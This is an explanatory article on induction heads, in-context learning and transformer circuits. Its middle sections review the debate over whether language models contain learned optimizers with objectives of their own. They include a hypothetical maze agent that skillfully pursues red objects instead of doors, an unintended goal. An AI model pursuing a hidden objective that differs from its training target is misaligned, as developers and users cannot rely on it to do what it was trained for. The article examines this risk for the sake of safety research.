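# Induction heads, in-context learning and the question of agency in language models

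## In-context learning and the parts of a transformer

In-context learning is a language model's improvement at a task, or at predicting text in general, as its input provides more information, while its weights stay fixed. For example, a user can type three English words with their French translations, add a fourth English word, and get its French translation without retraining the model. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) credit this ability with part of the success of transformers, the type of neural network that now dominates language processing.

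In 2021 and 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced much of the in-context learning in small models to a circuit they named the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. The finding matters to AI safety because some researchers suspected that whatever lets a network keep learning after training might be an optimizer with its own objective. How far the induction head counts against that suspicion depends on what the Anthropic researchers measured and in what kind of network.

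### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. For GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model that made in-context learning widely known, the average was about 0.7 words per token (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, such as the 50,257 used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020).

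The loss at a position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats at every position. Differences in loss correspond to ratios of probability, so a drop of 0.69 nats always means that the probability of the correct token doubled, whether from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.4 to 0.8.

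Training changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the average loss over a large body of text. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. In-context learning happens after training, when the weights are fixed and only the input changes.

### From embedding to output scores

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a set of parts that communicate through one shared channel. This description is mathematically equivalent to the usual one but makes the parts easier to study one at a time.

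The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (list of numbers) learned in training. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, which is 12,288 numbers wide in GPT-3. Each later layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. A single attention head uses only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, which leaves room for an early layer to store information that a particular later layer will read. The induction head depends on information passed between layers in this way.

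In a standard transformer, each block consists of an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. The attention layer runs several attention heads in parallel (96 per layer in GPT-3) and adds up their outputs.

An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. It multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then scores each position up to and including the current one by taking the dot product of that position's key and the current position's query. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, called the output matrix,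 and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head takes information from is separable from what it does with that information. A researcher can study the first by examining the query and key matrices alone, and the second by examining the value and output matrices alone.

The MLP layer processes the vector at each position separately. It expands the vector to a layer of units that is typically four times as wide as the stream, applies a non-linear function to each unit, and projects the result back down. Kaplan and colleagues count about 4d² parameters in the attention heads and 8d² in the MLP of a standard layer with a stream of width d, so the MLP holds two thirds of the layer's parameters. For GPT-3, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, the same formula gives 174 billion parameters for the attention heads and MLPs together, which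 is nearly the whole model.

After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into the probabilities used to compute the loss. A head can therefore raise a token's probability by adding the right vector to the stream.

A transformer with no layers could use only the current token to predict the next one, so at best it could learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". An MLP layer works on one position at a time, so only attention heads can bring in information from earlier text. Attention heads are therefore a reasonable place to look for in-context learning, but they may not account for all of it, because MLP layers can process the information the heads bring in. Elhage and colleagues admitted that they had made little progress in understanding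 MLP layers.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

Brown and colleagues used "in-context learning" to mean performing a task that the prompt specifies. In few-shot learning, the case they emphasized, the prompt contains worked examples followed by a new instance for the model to complete. They typically gave 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. One-shot learning allows a single example, and zero-shot learning allows only an instruction.

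In one test, they inserted a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word, so that "succession" became "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked for the original. GPT-3 got 8% of the words right with no examples in the prompt, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. Smaller models gained less from added examples, and no model could restore words spelled backwards.

It is less clear what happened inside the network in such a case. Brown and colleagues thought that GPT-3 probably learned to unscramble words on the spot, since such text is unlikely to be common in the training data. It must have learned to translate during training, so the examples in a translation prompt serve mainly to identify the task. Brown and colleagues left open where most other tasks fall between these two cases. This distinction matters for any claim about hidden optimizers, because recognizing a familiar task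 would seem to require much less machinery than working out a new one.

A few months earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had studied in-context learning without using tasks. They averaged the loss separately for each position in a context of 1,024 tokens and found that it falls as a power law: each doubling of the position lowers the loss by roughly the same proportion. They offered two possible explanations, the statistics of language or some general feature of the architecture and its training. Later work supports the first. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) treats the rate at which uncertainty about the next token shrinks with longer context as a measurable property of a body of text. It uses that rate, and how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance, to predict how fast transformers improve with more training data, and the predictions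 match experiments on two datasets well. This suggests that any predictor that can use the earlier text would show some of the fall in loss, whatever its mechanism.

Defining in-context learning by falling loss makes it much broader than few-shot learning. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose to count every case in which context non-trivially lowers the loss on later predictions, with few-shot learning as a narrow subset. Their examples start with storing an item and repeating it after a delay, and include resolving pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", a model has to use the rest of the sentence to work out what "it" refers to. "Learning" in this sense need not be elaborate, and a mechanism that only copies can qualify.

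Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, the second of the two Anthropic papers, adopted the broad notion. They preferred it because it does not depend on a choice of tasks, but conceded that it does not isolate specific behaviors. They also assumed that falling loss correlates, on average, with performance on tasks. That assumption now looks less certain. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two measures in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In all but the smaller models, the heads whose removal most reduced few-shot accuracy were largely different from those whose removal most reduced the fall in loss. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division in three further models. Much of the 2022 evidence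 on induction heads concerns falling loss, so it does not automatically apply to few-shot learning.

### The in-context learning score

Olsson and colleagues used a single number, the in-context learning score, to measure how much a model's loss falls over the course of a text, and tracked it through training. They ran each model on 10,000 pieces of text, each 512 tokens long, and compared the average loss at the 50th token with the average loss at the 500th. They call the choice of positions somewhat arbitrary. The first 50 tokens are usually enough to identify a text's language and document type, and the 500th token is near the end.

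Their formal definition subtracts the earlier loss from the later one, which gives a negative number when the model improves, although elsewhere in the same paper they state the difference the other way round. Yin and Steinhardt reverse the sign of the formal definition, and their order is the more convenient:

score = (average loss at token 50) − (average loss at token 500)

A higher score then means more learning from context. (Yin and Steinhardt also rename it "token-loss difference", to keep it apart from few-shot learning.)

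The score was about 0.4 nats in nearly all the trained models that Olsson and colleagues examined. The exceptions were ordinary one-layer models, which scored much lower. Since losses are logarithms, a gap of 0.4 nats means that the geometric average of the correct token's probability is about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. If that average were 0.10 at the 50th token, it would be about 0.15 at the 500th.

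An average like this can result from very different patterns. Every token might become 1.5 times as probable. Or nine tokens in ten might gain nothing while the tenth gains 4 nats, making it about 55 times as probable, as could happen when an unusual name reappears. The score is 0.4 in both cases, so it does not distinguish a general sharpening of the predictions from a few near-certain ones.

The score also doesn't capture everything a model draws from its context. Olsson and colleagues were puzzled to find almost the same score in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. The large model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its lead within the first ten tokens, and the score only compares positions from the 50th onwards. Moving the two positions made little difference to this pattern. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the same 0.4-nat improvement may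 be harder for a large model because it starts from a lower loss. A constant score is weak evidence that small and large models use the same mechanism, since different mechanisms could produce equal differences in loss.

### The two Anthropic papers

Elhage and colleagues published their paper in December 2021, and Olsson and colleagues, largely the same team, followed in March 2022. Jared Kaplan and Tom Brown, who were lead authors on the two OpenAI papers of 2020, co-wrote both the 2021 and 2022 papers. The team works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's internals what computation it performs, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. The 2021 paper tries this on transformers with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers.

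In their 2022 paper, Olsson and colleagues asked whether the induction heads found in those toy models could account for most in-context learning in large models. They studied 34 transformers, including small ones with one to six layers, some with MLP layers and some without, and a series of six models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest had less than a tenth as many parameters as GPT-3, which was then almost two years old. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect. They considered it strong and causal for small attention-only models, but for the large models they had mainly correlations.

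They also wrote, briefly, that they had seen no sign of an internal optimizer. This bears on the question that makes induction heads interesting beyond engineering, which is whether the mechanism that learns from context inside a language model is a simple copying rule or an optimizer that could have aims of its own.

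## What a learned optimizer is, and why in-context learning raised the suspicion of one

Researchers suspected that a trained network might contain an optimizer of its own even before GPT-3. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the idea its usual definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). When GPT-3 appeared a year later and proved able to learn from its prompt, its behavior seemed to fit that definition, but AI safety researchers had no way to see the mechanism. In the second half of 2020, they argued on online forums about what the mechanism was likely to be.

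### The 2019 definition

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for ones that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. A route planner qualifies because it generates candidate routes, computes the travel time of each and keeps the quickest. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm for neural networks, also qualifies because it searches for weights that give a low loss.

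Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but no search goes on inside it. The person who designed it searched for a shape that would hold water. Similarly, training optimizes image classifiers to make few errors, but they generally do not optimize anything while they sort pictures. A system's own objective can therefore differ from the one used to train it, and many systems have no objective of their own.

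If training produces a network that runs its own search, there are two optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer. Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", so a meta-optimizer sits one level above the training process and a mesa-optimizer one level below it. The term refers to the whole network and does not imply a smaller agent inside it.

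Each optimizer has an objective. Programmers specify the base objective, which for a language model is the loss. The mesa-objective is whatever the network's own search uses to compare options. Programmers don't specify this one, and training favors any mesa-objective that leads to good scores on the training data.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes. Every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that had learned to reach something red would navigate skillfully to a red object instead of a door. The reward can't correct it, because after training the agent's actions depend only on its own objective. Keeping the mesa-objective in line with the base objective is the problem they named inner alignment.

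They also compare training to evolution, which selects organisms for passing on their genes. Plants carry out heuristics that evolution has selected, but humans also plan for their own ends, as when they decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues say this analogy would not survive close scrutiny. They were sure that the machine learning systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and said that nobody knew whether later ones would. But they cited experiments in which recurrent networks (networks that carry a memory from one step to the next) had learned optimization algorithms, so the possibility was not purely speculative.

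The requirement of search was controversial from the start. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argued that "optimizer" covers two kinds of process. A selection process can generate and evaluate many candidates before choosing one. A control process, such as a thermostat, can't do this and has to steer a single situation as it unfolds. The 2019 definition covers only selection, a choice that Demski thought was not obviously right. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged a related gap in a footnote. They were worried about a system that pushes consistently toward an unsafe outcome, and they did not know whether search was necessary, or even sufficient, for that.

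### Learning with frozen weights

In August 2020, forum contributor Adam Scholl drew attention to a finding by Matt Botvinick, then DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, and his colleagues. Botvinick's team had trained recurrent networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network receives rewards for its actions instead of correct answers to imitate. Some of the tasks were bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which the network repeatedly chooses between options that give rewards at rates it does not know.

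After the researchers froze the weights, the networks still improved at each new problem as they played. They also adjusted faster when the payoff rates were volatile than when they were stable, much as people do. Botvinick's group concluded that a second reinforcement learning algorithm, which nobody had designed, had formed in the activations, the temporary values a network computes as it runs. They thought this would happen whenever reinforcement learning trains the weights of a system with memory on related tasks. Scholl considered this a fairly clear case of mesa-optimization, and tentative evidence that training tends strongly toward it.

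Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on alignment research, replied that the result followed from elementary theory and should not have changed anyone's mind. Suppose one option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, with chance deciding which is which at the start of each game. A player that ignores its past rewards will win half the time on average, whichever option it prefers. A player that moves to the option that has been paying better can get close to 80%. The best strategy therefore must depend on past rewards, and reinforcement learning tends to find good strategies. Shah compared this player to a network that plays the video game Pong and uses the ball's position to decide where to move the paddle.

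Shah accepted the phrase "learning algorithm" but disagreed with the conclusion that others drew from it. He argued that an experiment that records only behavior gives almost no evidence of mesa-optimization if the term means a search algorithm encoded in the weights, and that if it means improving without changes to the weights, any intelligent system would have it, so finding it is unsurprising. Hubinger agreed that the result gave no evidence about the internal structure of the networks.

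Another commenter, Nevan Wichers, suggested that a simple rule might be enough. The network could pick at random 10% of the time, and otherwise pick the image that had brought the most reward over the last ten steps. Such a rule learns from experience, but it doesn't consider possible actions and evaluate their results. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that researchers in the field think these networks do more than this, and that they seem to track the statistics an ideal player would need to choose well under uncertainty. Tracking these statistics would be a more impressive kind of learning, but it isn't a search over options either.

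Scholl's better reply was that networks of this type had also learned to find their way out of mazes, and that in one experiment the researchers had inferred from a network's choices that it planned ahead. Scholl found it hard to imagine how a network could find exits quickly and reliably without doing something that deserved to be called search. Shah answered that on such a broad reading, any generally capable system is a mesa-optimizer by definition, so discovering that a particular system is one gives no further reason to worry.

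I think this exchange settled less than either side's tone suggested.

Shah was right that improvement alone is weak evidence of search. But some tasks are hard to do well without comparing alternatives, and doing those tasks well is some evidence of search, even if only inspecting the network could confirm it.

### Locating a task and learning one

Later that month Abram Demski asked why the discussion was limited to reinforcement learning. Branwen had pointed out that GPT-3 also improved with its weights frozen, yet few people had treated this as a sign of an inner optimizer. One possible reason was that predicting text sounds harmless, while pursuing rewards sounds like the work of an agent. Demski dismissed this reason because the same inner learner could arise in either setting.

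Memory was a more serious difference. A recurrent network can carry what it has learned from one token to the next, whereas GPT-3 carries only the text and has to reconstruct whatever it has "learned" from the prompt at every step. Demski doubted that this mattered if the results were the same, and Branwen argued that a transformer with enough layers can recompute from the full text anything a recurrent network would have stored.

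The possibility Demski took most seriously was that GPT-3 simply had a very good model of text. By analogy, a system that predicts the weather in a place where rain always lasts exactly two days will forecast a second rainy day after the first, and nobody would call that learning. If the chance of rain instead rises with each rainy day in a row, the system's forecasts for a wet spell improve as it sees more of the spell. This looks like learning from examples, but the system is only applying a fixed fact about the climate. If the pattern itself keeps changing, a good forecaster has to work out which pattern currently holds, and its fixed model begins to resemble a general learning algorithm, though an optimizer doesn't obviously appear at any point in this series.

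Demski used this to separate locating a task from learning one, much as Brown and colleagues had contrasted translation with unscrambling words. A model locates a task when the prompt indicates which of its existing abilities to use. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had argued that GPT-3 does arithmetic this way, with the worked examples showing that the text is about addition rather than teaching the model to add. A model learns a task when it picks up from the prompt a procedure it did not acquire in training. Demski was unsure which of these GPT-3 does. Writing a Harry Potter parody, for instance, draws on a lot of earlier knowledge, but it may also be a new task that the model performs after a minimal demonstration.

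The difference matters for safety because a model that only locates tasks can do little that its training did not cover. One that learns on the fly has more room to become good at something its developers never tested, including pursuing an unintended goal. Demski came to see the two as ends of a fuzzy spectrum and saw no reason for future systems to stop partway along it. On that view, GPT-3's exact position on the spectrum mattered less than the direction in which models were moving.

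Mikulik and Hubinger, who helped write the 2019 definition, at first disagreed about what GPT-3's abilities implied. In forum comments collected in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, Mikulik doubted that anything worth calling learning could happen within a single step of a network's operation. Hubinger offered language modeling as a counterexample, since a model has to learn from the prompt what the writer is trying to do. Mikulik agreed that this was learning in the everyday sense, and gave the example of a future GPT that is shown new mathematical definitions and asked for original proofs, but said a task could require that sort of learning without requiring an inner reinforcement learning algorithm. Hubinger was less reassured, having long believed that language modeling met all the conditions for producing mesa-optimizers.

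### Whether predicting text rewards lookahead

John Maxwell, another forum contributor, suggested that if GPT-3 did search, the options it searched over could be possible continuations of the text. Programs that generate text sometimes use beam search, which extends several partial continuations one token at a time, multiplies the probabilities along each, and discards all but the most probable few. This is optimization in the 2019 sense, with continuations as the options and total probability as the objective. Maxwell argued that training might push a language model to do something similar internally.

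Maxwell's example was a rhyming poem about cheeses in which the next word is the name of a color. "Orange" seems the most likely word, but it is very hard to rhyme, while "marigold" is easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "orange" a probability of 0.5 and "marigold" 0.2, and that the best rhyming line to follow has a probability of 0.01 after "orange" and 0.05 after "marigold". Multiplying these gives 0.005 for "orange" and 0.01 for "marigold", so a model that looked ahead would rank "marigold" first. If the poet did write "marigold", that model would have a lower loss, and training would favor it.

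Maxwell worried that a model might then reuse this ability elsewhere. The training text could include chess problems, and planning a win against strong play helps predict their solutions. The model might acquire a general ability to plan because it helps with prediction, then use it in contexts that nobody had anticipated.

According to nostalgebraist, lookahead would seldom be worthwhile because even the best possible forecast of text, like that of weather, gets worse quickly with distance. People write to tell readers things they could not have guessed from what came before, and a model has only uncertain information about who is writing and for whom. After a few words, the continuation it predicts will almost always differ from the real one. An internal beam search would therefore use many parameters for a small gain.

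A commenter called capybaralet added an argument from probability theory. The probability of the next token is the sum of the probabilities of all the continuations that begin with it:

P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(next token, rest of text | text so far)

The sum runs over every possible "rest of text". A perfect predictor already gets the left-hand side right, so examining the continuations one by one cannot improve its prediction. Maxwell replied that no model is perfect during training, and that lookahead might be how an imperfect one gets closer. The reply is correct, but it shows only that lookahead could help, not that training would produce lookahead before a method that needs less computation. For example, a model could learn which words are easy to rhyme, an alternative Maxwell had mentioned.

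Another participant pointed out that choosing between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows, so some anticipation must occur all the time. Maxwell put this down to learned heuristics, which seemed less worrying because a model could not easily turn them to planning in an unfamiliar domain. Arguments about incentives could not determine which of these a given network used. (Anthropic researchers did later find a language model that selects rhyme words in advance.)

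### Four properties to keep apart

Much of the disagreement came from words with several meanings. Mikulik proposed that the participants use "learning" only for changes to the weights. "Search", "optimizer" and "agent" were also ambiguous. The disagreement involved four properties, and a system can have any of the first three without having the one after it.

A system adapts to context if its outputs improve as it receives more information while its rules stay the same. For example, a program can estimate how often a coin lands heads by adding one to the number of heads and dividing by the number of flips plus two. After 8 heads in 10 flips, it gives 9/12, or 0.75. Its estimate will usually get closer to the true probability with more flips, even though the program never compares one estimate with another.

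Searching over options means producing several candidates and keeping some over others. Natural selection does this with organisms without containing a description of fitness, because some variants leave more offspring. Attention heads are harder to classify, since a head scores many earlier positions and gives the most weight to the best match. One participant in the 2020 debate granted that this might be optimization in a trivial sense. But the head is looking up stored information, and the positions it scores are not alternative plans or answers.

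To represent an objective, a system must contain some quantity that stands for how good an option is. A program that fits a straight line to data by trying different slopes and keeping the one with the smallest squared error has an objective and searches for options that do well on it, so it fully meets the 2019 definition. Its objective covers only how well the line fits the data, not what anyone does with the result. This case is relevant to language models because MIT researchers later found that similar networks can contain small linear models, which the networks could train on a new task. Zewe's *Solving a machine-learning mystery* reported this finding.

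A goal about the world is an objective that concerns things outside the computation, which the system's outputs can change. Pursuing such a goal involves agency, which means choosing outputs for their expected effect on the goal. The agent that heads for red objects has such a goal within its maze. A weather model does not, since it can forecast rain correctly without ever choosing a forecast for its effect on what people do.

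A system does not have to acquire these properties in a fixed order. A thermostat holds a target temperature and changes the room to match it, but it never compares options. Shah therefore distinguished three levels of concern in an exchange with Mikulik. The broadest is that a network behaves badly in new situations for any reason. The narrowest is that it contains an explicit search algorithm, a model of the world and an objective. Shah wanted researchers to concentrate on the case in between, where a network competently pursues the wrong goal by whatever means. Mikulik largely agreed, and thought the 2019 paper had focused too narrowly on search.

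The properties can serve as a checklist for any mechanism that researchers find in a network:

| Question | Evidence for a yes | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Does it adapt to context? | Predictions or task performance improve with more context while the weights stay fixed | Good performance that is the same with or without the context |
| Does it search over options? | Several candidates exist in the activations, and a later step keeps one because it compares better | A good final answer, which a stored rule could also produce |
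| Does it represent an objective? | An internal quantity ranks the candidates, and editing it changes which one wins | Behavior that looks as if it maximizes something, as a bottle cap's does |
| Does it have goals about the world? | Outputs change when their expected consequences change, even if the accurate prediction stays the same | Text about goals, which any good predictor of human writing will produce |

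A learned optimizer in the 2019 sense requires a yes to the second and third questions, and agency requires a yes to the fourth. In 2020 the evidence on GPT-3 answered only the first, because that is the only one that behavior on ordinary prompts can settle. To answer the others, researchers must identify a mechanism and intervene on it, and their answers apply only to that mechanism. A large network can contain many mechanisms, so the same network could have both a head that only copies text and a circuit that plans.

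## How an induction head works, read from the weights of small models

The small models that Elhage and colleagues studied typically had 12 heads per layer, each working in 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. Without MLP layers, nearly every step from input tokens to output scores is a matrix multiplication. The main exception is the softmax inside each head.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

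Let W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O be a head's query, key, value and output matrices. Let x be the residual stream, with one vector x_j for each position j, and let A be the attention pattern, a table whose entry A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j. Elhage and colleagues write the head's output as

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x

The symbol ⊗, a tensor product, means that the two matrices act on different sides of x. The product W_O W_V transforms the vector at each position separately, and A mixes the results across positions. At a single position i, the formula becomes

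h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

So W_O and W_V affect the head's output only through their product. The same goes for W_Q and W_K, because the score that position i gives to position j before the softmax is x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j. A head therefore has two separable parts. The QK circuit, W_Qᵀ W_K, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, W_O W_V, determines how attending there affects the prediction.

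Multiplying each circuit by the embedding and unembedding matrices turns it into a table indexed by tokens. Each entry in the QK table measures how strongly one token attends to another. Each entry in the OV table measures how much attending to one token raises or lowers another token's score as the next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so a researcher can search it for large values but can't read all of it.

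Elhage and colleagues justify treating the circuits separately with a thought experiment in which the model runs on a text once to record every attention pattern, then again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run, the output scores are a linear function of the input tokens, and only the OV circuits operate.

### What a one-layer model can compute

In a model with one attention layer, the output scores are the sum of contributions from separate paths. One path runs straight from embedding to unembedding. Like a model with no layers, it can represent only bigrams, or statistics about adjacent pairs of tokens. Every other path runs through one head and involves an earlier token, the current token and the predicted one. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern a skip-trigram. For example, if "Israel" occurs anywhere earlier and the current token is "K", a head can raise the score of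 "nes", which continues "Knesset".

By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model copied, meaning that they raised the probability of whatever token they attended to. But the QK circuit attends only to tokens that could plausibly come next according to statistics stored in the weights. This is a crude kind of in-context learning, and it works poorly for combinations that were not in the training data.

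Splitting each head into two tables also causes characteristic errors. Suppose a head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. Both "in" and "at" must attend to "keep", and attending to "keep" must make both "mind" and "bay" more likely. The head then also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because the effect of attending to "keep" doesn't depend on which token attended to it.

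In the sequence A B C D A B, an induction head has to attend from the last B to C because C came after the earlier B. A skip-trigram can't use that relationship. In a one-layer model, the key at C comes only from C's own embedding and position, so it doesn't record that B came before.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove a version of this limit in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. Their task is to output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. They measure a transformer's size as the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of numerical precision. On texts of n tokens, a one-layer transformer needs a size at least proportional to n, while a two-layer transformer needs only a size proportional to log n.

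The proof that a small one-layer transformer can't solve the induction task uses a game with two players. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob has the position of one bit in it. Alice may send a single message, from which Bob must recover that bit. She doesn't know which bit he needs, so her message must contain at least k bits. To turn the game into an induction task, Alice's bits fill every second position of a text. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants, zeros before the others, and another question mark at the end. A transformer that solves the task will output Bob's bit at the last position. In a one-layer model, each head's output there is a weighted average, and Alice can summarize her share of it in a message whose length depends on the dimension and precision but not on k. If the transformer were small enough, she could send fewer than k bits, which contradicts the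 minimum.

The theorem describes how size must grow with the length of the text, so it does not explain why a particular model lacks induction heads. Twelve heads with 64 dimensions each and 16 bits of precision give a size of 12,288, which is six times the 2,048-token context of Elhage and colleagues' models. The stronger evidence for models of that size is empirical. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two layers, and Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues (2023), who had difficulty training one-layer transformers to do the task but succeeded with two layers.

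### Shifting the key by one token

A head in the second layer reads a residual stream that already contains the outputs of the first layer. It can use an earlier head's output to compute its queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition respectively. Q- and K-composition change where the second head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves.

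The simplest induction head uses K-composition. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. It can do this regardless of the text because the model adds a code for each position to the queries and keys. The code consists of sine waves, so moving one position along is a fixed rotation of the code, which the QK circuit can learn. The head's OV circuit then writes which token came before into a part of the residual stream that later heads can read separately from the current token's embedding. After this layer, the third position in A B C D A B holds the information that its own token is C and the previous token is B.

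The induction head in the second layer forms its keys from the record of the previous token and its queries from the current token. The score is therefore high wherever the token before a position is the same as the current token. In Elhage and colleagues' notation, the QK circuit contains a term

Id ⊗ A_prev ⊗ W

in which Id leaves the query information at its own position, A_prev is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, which has moved the key information forward by one, and W compares the two tokens. For the head to work, W must give a high score to identical tokens.

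The OV circuit handles the simpler step, copying, by using the embedding of the attended token to raise that token's logit. The head chooses where to attend by matching the current token to the token just before the attended position, so it can repeat what came next without any stored information about which tokens usually follow which. When the current token hasn't occurred before, the heads in these models attend mostly to a special token at the start of the text and add almost nothing to the prediction.

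### The arithmetic of one prediction

In the sequence A B C D A B, the model has just read the second B and has to predict the next token. Suppose a matching position scores 6 and every other position scores 0.

| Position | Token | Previous token, as recorded in the key | Score from the last B | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | B | A | 0 | 0.002 |
| 3 | C | B | 6 | 0.988 |
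| 4 | D | C | 0 | 0.002 |
| 5 | A | D | 0 | 0.002 |
| 6 | B | A | 0 | 0.002 |

The softmax gives C a weight of e⁶ / (e⁶ + 5), or about 0.988. The earlier B at position 2 gets almost no weight, even though it matches the current token, because the head compares the current token with the token *before* each position.

Suppose next that the OV circuit raises C's logit by 12 and that the other 49,999 tokens stay at zero. The probability of C is then e¹² / (e¹² + 49,999), which is about 0.765. If C does come next, the loss is 0.27 nats, compared with 10.8 nats if the model had no information. An increase of 6 would give C a probability of only 0.008, so a copying head has to act strongly to make much difference on its own. In a real model, other heads and the direct path also contribute to the logits.

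For a given score, the match gets less attention as the text gets longer, because the attention is divided among more positions. In a context of 2,048 tokens with a single match, a score of 6 would give C an attention weight of only 0.16. The score would have to be about 12 to bring the weight back to 0.988.

In ordinary text, this mechanism is useful for names. The tokenizer used in one later study splits the surname "Dursley" into " D", "urs" and "ley". Few words contain "urs" followed by "ley", but once the name has appeared, an induction head can complete it at every later mention.

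### A definition by behavior

Elhage and colleagues first identified induction heads as a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Olsson and colleagues needed a definition they could also apply to large models, whose weights they could not read this way. They define an induction head by two properties that it shows on a random sequence of tokens that repeats:

- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token, or of the last few tokens.
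- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

A simple copying head that attends to plausible next tokens could look like an induction head on ordinary prose. Testing on random tokens rules out this explanation, because plausibility doesn't help such a head on a random sequence. Olsson and colleagues report that heads show the two properties to varying degrees, with a clear group of high scorers. In small attention-only models, these behavioral scores correlated well with measurements made directly on the weights.

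The definition let others search public models for induction heads. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, found candidates in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards. He gave the models a passage whose first paragraph appeared twice. In the best of these heads, virtually every token in the second copy attended to the token after its counterpart in the first. This shows that the behavior exists in those models but doesn't identify the circuit that produces it.

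### Checking the weights

Elhage and colleagues ran several tests of their account of the two-layer model. In one, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, which is unlike anything in its training data. The heads they had identified still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token, as the account predicts.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also examines the weights using eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales it. If an OV table has an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue, some combination of tokens raises its own scores when the head attends to it. A head that copies all tokens should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative as positive ones.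 Similarly, positive eigenvalues in the matching term of the QK circuit mean that tokens tend to match themselves. Dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values gives one number per circuit, which is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive. Every induction head in the model had a value close to 1 for both circuits.

Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, but this did not guarantee positive eigenvalues, since a large product of two matrices could just as well have had negative ones. They acknowledge that the measure has a weakness, because positive eigenvalues do not ensure that every token raises its own score. For example, the 2 × 2 table with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the first token lowers its own score by 1. Positive eigenvalues are still good evidence of copying on average, and in these models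 they agreed with direct inspection of the weights.

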